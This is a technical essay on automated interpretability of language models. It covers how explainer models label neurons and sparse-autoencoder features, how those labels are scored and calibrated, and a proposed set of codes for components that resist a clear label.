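# Teaching automated explainers to say a model component has no clear meaning

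## How automated explainers label model components

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe the inner parts of another. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers at each layer, and those numbers contain whatever the model has computed about the text. Researchers try to give a short plain-language label to individual parts of the model, called components. A single model can have millions of components, so researchers use a second language model, called the explainer, to write the labels. Some components have no meaning that a phrase could capture, but the explainer almost always labels those too.

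The simplest component is a neuron, a single unit that outputs one number for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model reads. An activation vector is the list of all the numbers a layer produces at one token. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so much of the field now works with features, the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a few active units out of very many. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines it by two equations. The encoder maps an activation x to f = ReLU(Ex + e), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Df + d. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active units, so typically fewer than 1% of the features are non-zero on any one input. SAEs commonly have between 16,384 and 262,144 features.

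### One feature, from text to grade

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, illustrate their open-source pipeline with one real feature. They first run a large body of text through the model, 10 million tokens in their main experiments, and record where the feature activates. It activates in snippets such as "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". They then show activating snippets to an explainer, Llama 3.1 70b Instruct, an open model from Meta. It normally sees 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed underneath. For this feature the label came out as "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", plus a rider about returns and reversals. (A person would probably have started with the rider.)

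Finally, a language model called the scorer grades the label. It gets the label and a handful of snippets, including "We needed to go back to" and "frozen pizzas, snacks", and has to identify those that activate the feature. It answers with a string of ones and zeros, and the label's grade is the share of correct answers. Grading costs much more than labelling. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling at $200 per million features, and of this kind of grading at $588 per 100,000.

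*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) started this line of work at OpenAI by labeling neurons. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 excerpts through an older model, GPT-2 XL, and took the five that activated each neuron most strongly. GPT-4 received these as a list of tokens with their activation values and wrote a label. A second GPT-4 call then used the label to guess the neuron's activations on unseen text.

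GPT-2 XL has 307,200 of these neurons, and every one got a label. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. A little over 1,000, or roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

Researchers have since improved parts of this method but kept its basic structure. Lee and colleagues replaced the token-by-token list with ordinary text and a list of the activating tokens, which cut the prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. Paulo and colleagues draw their examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because labels written from the strongest examples alone tend to miss the weaker ones. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still describes a typical pipeline in which the explainer receives a sample of documents and writes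 a description of 10 to 20 tokens, which is then scored by a correlation. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts labels for many models, offers the 2023 method with its default prompts under the name *oai_token-act-pair*.

### What the scores measure

A score means little without its chance level, the value that a label with no connection to the component would get.

In simulation, the original scoring method, a scorer reads the label and predicts how strongly the component activates on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations, with 0 as the chance level.

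In detection, the yes-or-no test from the example above, the scorer predicts which whole texts activate the component. If the test set has equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. In a July 2024 blog post, EleutherAI, the research group behind the Paulo pipeline, described test sets with 50 activating texts and 20 non-activating ones, on which a scorer that always answered "yes" would be right 71% of the time. The group therefore reported balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two kinds of text, so that guessing again gives 0.5.

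Fuzzing applies the same test to individual tokens. The scorer sees texts with some tokens marked, sometimes the activating ones and sometimes others, and judges whether the marks fit the label. Random guessing again scores 0.5 on balanced data.

Embedding scoring needs no chat model. A small text-embedding model turns the label and each text into vectors. The score is the chance that a random activating text lies closer to the label than a random non-activating one, so a useless label scores 0.5.

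Intervention scoring evaluates a label by the component's effect on the model's output. Researchers amplify the feature while the model writes, then measure how much more probable a scorer finds the label after the altered text than after unaltered text. For a label z, the score is the average of log p(z | altered text) minus the average of log p(z | unaltered text). An unrelated label should score near 0. Strong interventions are easier to interpret than weak ones, so Paulo and colleagues compare features at a fixed strength. They also shuffle labels among features to get a baseline. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) uses a simpler, related test in which a judge is given a label and must pick which of three sets of texts came from amplifying the feature. Random guessing would be right one-third of the time, and for one group of GPT-2 small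 features, the judge was right 34% of the time with labels from the standard method.

For the four scores that work from input texts, Paulo and colleagues report these medians, with the middle half of the labels in brackets:

| Score | Chance | Random label | Label by Llama 3.1 70b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | −0.02 | 0.29 (0.28–0.32) |
| Detection | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
| Fuzzing | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) |
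| Embedding | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.67 (0.57–0.80) |

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the GPT-4 labels with the highest confidence, so a high score is weaker evidence for a label than it seems.

### Explainers that read activations directly

The explainers so far never touch the model's internals. They read texts and infer. Two newer kinds take the activation itself as input.

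An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the oracle's input consists of a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the method scales an activation vector v to the length of the oracle's own internal state h, then adds it to h: h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖. The oracle accepts one or more vectors, which can be raw activations or SAE feature directions, and answers in ordinary text.

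Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. These came from three sources: questions about the instructions a chat assistant had received, yes-or-no classification tasks, and a task of predicting the tokens just before or after the activation. The oracle also generalised to models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. It named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Karvonen and colleagues write that they did not train the oracle to express uncertainty, and that it frequently answers even when its confidence is low.

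A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is trained without questions or answer keys. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. The first turns an activation h into a text z of a few short paragraphs, and the second uses only z to produce ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Both learn to reduce the reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖², averaged over many activations. The second model learns by ordinary regression, and the first learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for texts that lead to more accurate reconstructions.

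The first model produced nonsense when started from scratch, so the team began by fine-tuning both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the source texts. They measure progress as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a system that always outputs the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy. Fine-tuning on the summaries alone raised this fraction to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

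This objective does not check whether the text is true. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA produced text that falsely said the passage cited a particular chronicle. The general theme was right but the detail was false, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found to be the usual pattern. They also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training. Anthropic still uses NLAs in audits of its models before release. The training objective discourages empty text, because the second model would then have little better to output than the average activation. A half-right guess about the theme should usually score higher than no guess.

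### Why a label always comes back

None of the explainer prompts published with Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability* and the NLA work lets the model answer that there is no pattern.

Paulo and colleagues ask the explainer for an interpretation that "thoroughly encapsulates possible patterns". They tell it that if the examples are uninformative, "you don't need to mention them", and that the last line of its reply must be the finished label. In a longer version of the prompt, they ask the explainer to reason in steps and look for patterns "if there are any". The worked example in that version includes the words "No interesting patterns" as an intermediate step, about the tokens around the marked ones, but it still ends with a label.

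In an example from EleutherAI, one feature of a small model called Pythia activated on function words and punctuation, and the explainer found nothing in common among the preceding tokens. A second list showed the tokens that the feature makes more likely to come next, including "her", "she" and "herself". The explainer used these to label the feature correctly. Without the second list, it would have had to base the label on function words and punctuation.

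One prompt in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* gives the explainer a list of tokens, with instructions to "disregard any noise in the list" and answer only with the summary. Another forbids it to mention noisy or unrelated strings. These instructions are sensible for a list with a pattern and some noise, but an explainer that follows them exactly has no permitted answer when the whole list is noise. The NLA's prompt states that the model "must then produce an explanation for the vector", in four or five snippets.

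The Paulo pipeline uses a "no pattern" label in scoring but does not give it to the explainer as an option. One score, called surprisal, compares each label with a fixed baseline that reads "Various unrelated sentences".

Automated explainers often give a vague label instead of saying that they found no clear meaning. Paulo and colleagues had an explainer label one feature twice, using different samples of the texts that activate it. From the strongest examples, the explainer wrote that the feature responds to descriptions of food and eating, and this label scored 0.89 on detection. From a random sample, it wrote about tokens near prepositions, articles and words of possession, and that label scored 0.54. The second label reads as if the explainer had found no pattern but had to write something, even though the feature did have a meaning. Neuronpedia gives a similar case, a feature that an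 older prompt labelled "citation numbers". A newer prompt also lists the tokens that follow the strongest activation. For this feature, every one of those tokens was the number 8, and the label became "say 8".

As a control, Paulo and colleagues ran the pipeline on an SAE with random, untrained weights. The explainer labelled those features as well. Its labels had a median fuzzing score of 0.55, compared with 0.51 for labels assigned at random.

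Averages make all this hard to see. The median detection score is 0.74, but a quarter of the labels score below 0.63, and a quarter of *random* labels score above 0.58. Filtering features before scoring them makes the results look even better. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a mean interpretability score over 100 features drawn from a pool already filtered by activation and number of contexts. That is a fair way to compare SAEs, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to believe the label on a particular feature.

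Paulo and colleagues state that they expect features without a simple interpretation to come out of the pipeline with a label and a poor score, and they leave it to the user to filter them. A poor score is therefore the closest the pipeline comes to abstaining. But as Kim and colleagues point out, a poor score can mean either that the component has no pattern or that the explainer missed one that exists.

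### Measuring abstention and confidence

An abstention is the explainer's decision to return no label, with or without a reason. To judge whether a pipeline abstains well, one needs a confidence for each label (the explainer's own estimate, or a scorer's grade standing in for it) and a trustworthy check of some labels. Take ten invented components:

| Component | Label | Confidence | Label right? | Has a describable meaning? |
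|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | legal citations | 0.98 | yes | yes |
| B | days of the week | 0.94 | yes | yes |
| C | formal tone | 0.88 | no | no |
| D | cold weather | 0.80 | yes | yes |
| E | closing brackets in code | 0.76 | yes | yes |
| F | transitions between ideas | 0.72 | no | no |
| G | French verbs | 0.68 | yes | yes |
| H | citation numbers | 0.64 | no | yes |
| I | apologies | 0.35 | yes | yes |
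| J | various nouns | 0.25 | no | no |

Coverage is the share of components that receive a label, and selective risk is the share of those labels that are wrong. If the explainer labels everything, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 40%. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.75, only A to E keep their labels. Coverage falls to 50%, and selective risk falls to 20% because only C's label is wrong. With a cut-off of 0.90, only A and B keep their labels, so coverage is 20% and selective risk is 0%.

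Of the five abstentions at 0.75, those on F and J are correct. The other three are false abstentions, because G, H and I all have a describable meaning. The label for H was wrong, so dropping it improves the selective risk, even though "no clear meaning" would also be a wrong verdict on H.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. Answers A to D have a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.75, a gap of 0.15. Answers E to H have a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.50, a gap of 0.20. Answers I and J have a mean confidence of 0.30 and an accuracy of 0.50, also a gap of 0.20. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.18.

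AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, not their size. It is the chance that a random right label has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table has six right labels and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right label has the higher confidence in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.71.

The ECE can change while the AUROC stays the same. For example, halving every confidence in the table raises the ECE to 0.25 but leaves the AUROC at 0.71. If the cut-off were halved too, it would still keep the same five labels. But anyone who took the new confidences at face value would think that "legal citations" was as likely to be wrong as right.

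## Sorting the reasons a component resists a label

An abstention without a reason is hard to act on. If a feature never activated in the sample, the remedy is more text or a better-trained SAE. If it activates for three unrelated reasons, the remedy is three labels. If its examples have nothing in common, the sensible thing is to stop spending money on it. "No clear meaning" covers all of these findings and two more, so a pipeline should return one of five codes instead:

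| Code | Finding | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| NO-EVIDENCE | Too few activating texts to judge | Search for more inputs, or retrain the SAE |
| OUTPUT-ONLY | The activating texts share nothing, but the effect on the model's output is coherent | Label the effect |
| SEVERAL | Two or more separate patterns | Give each pattern its own label |
| NOT-IN-WORDS | A measurable pattern that the explainer cannot state from examples | Record the measurement |
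| NO-PATTERN | Plenty of data, and every test failed | Abstain, and list the tests |

A pipeline can assign the codes in seven steps:

1. Count the distinct texts that activate the component. Paulo and colleagues show their explainer 40 snippets, and EleutherAI's test sets used another 50 activating texts, so about 90 is a reasonable minimum. Below that, search for more. If the search fails, return NO-EVIDENCE.
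2. List the tokens that the component makes more likely and less likely.
3. Ask the explainer for one label based on the activating texts, and test it on unseen texts. If it passes, keep it, and add a second label for the output effect if the token list is coherent.
4. If the label fails but the token list is coherent, amplify the component. If the output changes as the list predicts, return OUTPUT-ONLY.
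5. Otherwise, sort the activating texts into clusters, then label and test each cluster separately. If two or more labels pass, return SEVERAL. If only one passes, keep it and mark it as partial.
6. Measure whether the activation follows something that snippets cannot show, such as the position in the document. If so, return NOT-IN-WORDS.
7. If nothing has worked, return NO-PATTERN.

The order is a judgement about cost, and the cut-offs will need tuning for each model.

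### Dead features

Researchers disagree about how inactive a feature must be to count as dead. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, counted a feature as dead only if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, suggests an activation rate below 0.01%, adjusted to the setting. But a feature just under that rate would activate almost 1,000 times in 10 million tokens, which is usually more than enough for an explainer. Step 1 therefore counts texts, regardless of whether anyone has called the feature dead.

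Many features are dead before training begins. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to the average activation, μ. A new feature with weights w activates on an input x only if z = w·x is above zero, and z has two parts:

z = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first part is the same for every input. In the toy example, one dimension of the activation is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A feature with a weight of +0.01 on the large dimension always activates because that weight adds 10 to z every time, while a feature with a weight of −0.01 never activates because 10 is subtracted instead. Training cannot easily fix the second feature, because an inactive feature receives no gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust weights.

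Simon and colleagues measure the problem by γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, the size of the average activation relative to the variation around it. They derive the share of features that start out permanently below zero as Φ(−C/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 samples. This share is about 0.001% at γ = 1 and 39% at γ = 15, roughly the value for the protein model AlphaFold3. Many SAEs also keep only the k highest-scoring features on each token, so features that never rank in the top k are dead too. Together the two mechanisms left 98% of the AlphaFold3 features dead at the start. Subtracting μ from the activations beforehand reduced this to below 5%.

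In language models, the share of dead features also depends on which part of the network the SAE is trained on. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared the output of the attention layers, which move information between tokens, with the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to. Attention outputs effectively use only about 60% of their dimensions, against about 90% for the residual stream, so randomly chosen feature directions fit them badly. Starting the features in directions that the activations use, with an optimiser that updates only active features, cut the dead share from 87% to below 1% in an SAE with a million features. An older remedy, an extra loss term that trains dead features on the remaining error, also works well in some cases. It reduced the dead share from 49% to 0.2% in one SAE with 32,768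 features.

The 2024 figures from Anthropic are now mostly history. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, and Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, report more recent rates, which still run from zero to almost 90%:

| Source | Model and training | Number of features | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | 1M / 4M / 34M | 2% / 35% / 65% |
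| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 attention output, 32 active per token | 16,384 / 32,768 / 65,536 | 69% / 80% / 87% |
| Wang and colleagues | Same layer, residual stream, 32 active | 16,384 / 32,768 / 65,536 | 27% / 46% / 61% |
| Wang and colleagues | Same layer, residual stream, 128 active | 16,384 / 32,768 / 65,536 | 0.1% / 0.1% / 0.4% |
| Huang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, 64 active, 10M tokens | 16,384 / 65,536 | 24% / 49% |
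| Naihin and Stambler | Qwen3-8B, standard SAE, comparison of dictionary sizes | Baseline / three times as many | 77% / 89% |
| Naihin and Stambler | Qwen3-8B, layer 18, 500M tokens | 65,536 | 0% |

The two residual-stream rows for Llama are the best argument against reading a dead feature as "no meaning". With 65,536 features, the dead share falls from 61% to 0.4% when the SAE may use 128 features per token instead of 32. An audit that counted dead features as meaningless would report a huge difference in the model's interpretability, even though the model is the same and only the SAE changed.

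Some features that seem "dead" can also be activated with the right input. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* described such features in Gemma-2 SAEs by their effect on the output, then used the descriptions to find inputs that activated them. Failing to find such an input is only weak evidence that a feature is dead, because rare features can stop activating when the wording changes. Huang and colleagues paraphrased texts that activated rare features in GPT-2. In their widest SAE, those features stayed active only 47% of the time on held-out texts. One feature ranked last of the 128 allowed to be active, and fell to 155th when the text was reworded.

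For example, step 1 finds no activating texts for the toy feature with the weight of −0.01, and inputs suggested by its output tokens don't activate it either. The constant part of z is −10, so if the varying part has a standard deviation of 1, no ordinary input will activate the feature. The code is NO-EVIDENCE, with a note to retrain the SAE on centred activations. If the constant part were −5 instead, about three tokens in 10 million would activate the feature, and the note should be to use more text.

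### Dense features

Dense features give the explainer more activating texts than it can use. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) count a feature as dense if it activates on more than 10% of tokens. It had been unclear whether such features were artefacts of SAE training, and some researchers had added penalties to remove them.

Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They removed from the activations all the directions that the dense features span, and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE learned dense features as before. This held for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 features. Training for longer did not reduce the number of dense features. The density therefore comes from the model's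 activations.

Dense features also tend to form antipodal pairs, two features that point in almost exactly opposite directions. An SAE feature's activation cannot be negative, so the SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. To find the pairs, Sun and colleagues multiply the cosine similarity of two features' encoder directions by that of their decoder directions, and keep each feature's highest product with any other feature. Perfect opposites score (−1) × (−1) = 1. Most dense features score above 0.9, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens.

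They then sorted the dense features of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, each with its own test:

| Class | What the activation follows | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation stronger than 0.4 in either direction |
| Context-binding | The topic currently under discussion, whatever it is | Amplification shifts the continuation to the expected topic in over 75% of the cases where it changes |
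| Nullspace | Parts of the activation with little direct effect on the next token | Over 20% of the encoder weight lies in the 10 weakest output directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word type predicts activation with an AUROC above 0.75 |
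| PCA | The main direction in which activations vary | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

The mix of dense feature types changes with depth. Early layers mostly have features for position and word type, and middle layers have the context-binding ones. The share of dense features is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers, as nullspace and alphabet features appear. At layer 25, nullspace features make up 40% of the dense features and alphabet features 20%. Dense features in layers 0 to 4 span similar directions, those in layers 10 to 22 span a different set, and those in the last few layers differ from both.

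Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense features. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of ordinary features.

An explainer that sees only activating snippets has little chance with most of these classes. A 32-token snippet does not show how far into a document it comes. The quantity behind a nullspace feature is not in the text at all. For context-binding features, the usual sampling actively hides the pattern. Sun and colleagues had a language model label one of them, feature 7541 in layer 12, many times. Given five examples from a single document, it wrote specific labels such as "References to the Beautiful Creatures book series". Given five examples from different documents, it wrote "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". (Most pipelines draw their examples from many documents.)

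To check that the specific labels meant something, Sun and colleagues amplified feature 7541 or its antipodal partner while the model continued a text. A judge then decided which feature's examples the continuation resembled. The judge was undecided 4% of the time when the examples came from the same document and 71% when they came from other documents. Sun and colleagues cannot rule out some very abstract meaning that holds in every document, but a meaning that changes with the document fits the results better.

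*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a protein model, also found almost no clearly interpretable features in a high-frequency band and moved on to rarer ones. That is reasonable for a study that needs interpretable examples, but a pipeline that has to account for a whole dictionary can't skip those features, because they are part of how the model works.

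High density doesn't prove that a feature has meaning, either. Simon and colleagues' toy feature with the weight of +0.01 activates on everything and carries no information. Naihin and Stambler found many features in a standard SAE that mainly detect large activations. A model rescales its activations before each layer uses them, so their size has little effect. High density is therefore a good reason to take the measurements in step 6.

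Feature 14325 in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B belongs under NOT-IN-WORDS. It is in the nullspace class, whose features activate on texts that are hard to interpret and mostly promote odd strings that the model rarely saw in training. Steps 3 to 5 would probably fail. But the combined activation of feature 14325 and its antipodal partner closely follows the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, which measures the model's uncertainty. Removing the feature's direction changes the entropy far more than removing random features does. The pipeline can record "follows output entropy" as a measurement, a phrase that a person could have written but that an explainer reading snippets could not have found.

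Ordinary features can also have hidden roles of this kind, which a list of activating texts would not reveal. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the model's weights to find features that direct the next layer's attention. They set such a feature to zero and measured how the attention pattern changed. For features that affect where a token's attention goes, the change was typically at least 43 times as large as for a matched comparison feature.

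### Patterns in the output

Output-based descriptions start from what a component does to the next token. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability* tests two ways of making them. The first, VocabProj, takes the feature's direction v and computes

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

where W_U is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token. The highest and lowest entries of w are the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses most. This takes a single matrix multiplication. The second method, TokenChange, amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. In both cases, an explainer turns the list into a label.

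For Gemma-2 features in the residual stream, a judge picking the amplified text out of three sets was right 49% of the time with labels from activating examples, 57% with VocabProj labels, and 55% with TokenChange labels. Labels from examples were usually better at predicting which inputs activate a feature. Combining the sources gave the best results overall, so step 3 keeps both labels when both are good. For example, one feature activates on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Only the two facts together suggest its role in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

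Scores based on inputs can hide the fact that a feature is about the model's output. Parkhamchuk and Payne, working in the SPAR research programme, checked EleutherAI's labels for 50 Gemma-2 features by hand. They judged 19 inadequate, and seven of those described the inputs of a feature that was about the next token. A person labelled one of these features as anticipating a word related to applications. That label scored 55% on detection, while the pipeline's description of the inputs scored 85.5%. A pipeline that relies on detection alone will therefore select the less useful label, so step 4 needs a test that amplifies the component.

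Many features have no coherent token list. Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and its effect is concentrated on few tokens. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models meet this test, averaged over layers. The exact share depends on their cut-offs, but the trend with depth is robust. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rises from almost zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. OUTPUT-ONLY should therefore be rare in Llama's early layers, and a failed token list there is weak evidence about whether the feature has a meaning.

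For example, feature 15287 in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, an alphabet feature, activates on 16% of tokens, so data is plentiful. A label based on the activating texts would probably fail, because they need not share a topic or a word. But 98 of the 100 tokens that the feature affects most begin with R. If amplification confirms the effect, the code is OUTPUT-ONLY and the label is "next token begins with R". A rule that discards dense features would have removed this one but kept most of the layer's 114 alphabet features, of which only 21 are dense.

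### Several patterns

A polysemantic component responds to several unrelated things. An explainer asked for one label either describes one of them and omits the rest, or writes a label broad enough to fit them all.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that gives each component five labels. It collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a component's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model label each cluster from its 20 strongest excerpts. To test a label, a language model writes texts that fit it. The score is the chance that the component activates more strongly on one of these than on an unrelated text, so 0.5 would normally mean guessing. The comparison methods give one label per component:

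| Components | Best of five labels | Average of five | One label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The first column overstates how well the method works, because picking the best of five attempts is enough to beat chance. In the PRISM experiments, GPT-2 XL neurons given other neurons' labels still scored 0.65 on the best of five. The gain from 0.65 to 0.85 is real, but the average label is no better than a single label from the 2023 method. For SAE features, five labels bring no benefit. That makes sense if the SAE has already separated most of the concepts, though the low scores in both rows suggest that the test is also poorly suited to these features.

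Several labels are better than an abstention when each passes on its own and together they cover most of the activations, because they give someone who sees the neuron activate on a document a short list of possible causes. If the labels are nearly identical, the component has one pattern and the pipeline should merge them. If almost any text would fit at least one of the labels, the pipeline should drop them all. PRISM always makes five clusters, so the number of labels it produces isn't evidence of how many patterns a component has.

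Neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL shows how a component can be classed as SEVERAL. OpenAI's earlier work had listed it as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM's clusters produced labels about quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and the articles "a" and "an" before nouns. A single phrase covering all of these would be too broad to be useful. If at least two of the labels pass when tested on unseen text, the pipeline should return those and leave out any that fail.

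### No coherent pattern

The PRISM team also built a control with no pattern by replacing the strongly activating excerpts with random sentences, shuffling the highlighted words and sorting everything into arbitrary clusters. The explainer still labelled these clusters, and its labels scored 0.54 on average and 0.68 for the best of five, about the same as labels taken from other neurons. In the procedure, this control passes step 1 because there is plenty of text, and fails steps 3 and 5 because no label does better than one taken from another neuron. It has no output effect to examine, and random sentences should not follow position or entropy, so its code is NO-PATTERN.

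Real features are less clear-cut, because even a good label can score poorly. Parkhamchuk and Payne describe a feature that a person labelled as responding to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. The label held up when they tested it by hand, yet it scored 30.5% on detection, well below chance. They attribute this to the qualifications in careful labels, which are hard for a scorer to apply. A person should therefore try a few inputs by hand before an important component gets this code.

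The dense features that Sun and colleagues could not explain would also receive the code NO-PATTERN for now. The code means only that six particular tests failed, and the pipeline should store a list of those tests with it. Experts judge some features to be noise, but repeated attempts sometimes produce a good label after the first attempt fails, and the next person can use the list to decide where to start.

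## Testing a label before accepting it

The procedure above keeps a label if it passes a test on unseen texts. A single detection score is not enough, because a bad label can score well for several reasons, and each needs its own test. The table lists the tests roughly in order of the resources they require, from least to most.

| Test | What it catches | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Enough test texts | Lucky guesses | None beyond scoring about 100 texts |
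| Shuffled labels | Test sets that give away the answers | A second scoring run |
| Close negatives | Labels that are too broad | A search for similar texts and another scoring run |
| New texts | Features that ignore much of what the label covers | One request to a language model, then running the new texts through the model under study |
| Rewordings and translations | Labels that hold only in some wordings or languages | One set of translated sentences, shared by all features |
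| Neighbouring features | Labels that fit many features equally well | About 32 times the cost of an ordinary score |
| A second SAE | Features that appear in only one training run | Training one more SAE |
| A randomised model | High scores that require no learning by the model | Training one more SAE and labelling a sample of its features |

### Lucky guesses and leaky test sets

If a scorer guesses on a balanced test set of 20 texts, the probability of 15 or more right answers is

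P(X ≥ 15) = [C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.021

where C(20,15) is the number of ways to choose 15 texts out of 20. A 2% risk sounds small, but if an SAE had 16,384 features and every label were useless, about 339 of the labels would still score 0.75 or more. With 100 texts, the expected number is below 0.01.

Raising the cut-off is a poor substitute for using more texts. A pipeline that tests 16,384 useless labels needs a cut-off of 19 right answers out of 20, or 70 out of 100, to let through fewer than one on average. If a good label lets the scorer answer correctly 80% of the time, it would reach 19 out of 20 only 7% of the time, but 70 out of 100 more than 99% of the time.

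All this assumes that a scorer without a useful label can only guess, which depends on how the test set was built. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing, in which the scorer judges marked tokens. In the runs that Neuronpedia stores for GPT-2 small, non-activating texts have an average of 3.6 marks and activating texts only 1.9, because the software chooses the marks differently for the two kinds. Chen wrote a rule that uses neither the label nor the text and answers "yes" if the number of marks differs from the number the software puts on non-activating texts. Over 500 features, the rule's balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models given the labels.

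Chen had to give this rule the number of marks on the non-activating texts. A second rule, which used only the unlabelled marks, still reached 0.902 on another 500 features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On a small set of runs for Gemma-2-2B, the comparison was inconclusive. EleutherAI's current software has a similar flaw. By default, it always marks the same position in non-activating texts and rarely marks it in activating ones, so a rule that uses only that position scores 0.978.

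The language models don't seem to have used the number of marks, and removing the clues did not change the score of the one model Chen retested, so the stored scores are not necessarily inflated. But a score of 0.84 is weak evidence for a label when counting marks scores 0.97 on the same test.

Chen proposes treating a score as evidence only if the real label beats every simple rule that ignores labels and a label taken from another feature does not. In one experiment with texts cut at random points, simulation scores showed the kind of gap to look for, averaging 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

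Shuffled labels also show how much scores vary by chance in a particular pipeline. This control is worth repeating whenever the settings change, because *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that the choice of settings accounts for most of the variance in scores.

### Labels that are too broad

Even on a test set with no errors, a label that is too broad can score well above chance. Suppose a feature activates on the names of infectious diseases and its label is "medical text". All 50 activating texts are medical, so the scorer gets them right. Only two of the 50 random non-activating texts are medical, so it gets the other 48 right too, for a balanced accuracy of 0.98. If the random texts are replaced by 50 medical texts that don't activate the feature, the scorer gets all of those wrong and the balanced accuracy drops to 0.50.

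The label has high recall (it covers most of the feature's activations) but low precision (most of the texts it describes do not activate the feature). If the feature activates on one text in 1,000 and 4% of the other texts are medical, only about one medical text in 41 activates it. Testing the label against random non-activating texts hardly measures this low precision, because only 4% of them are medical. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that the usual scores depend disproportionately on recall, so broad labels score well even when they are inaccurate.

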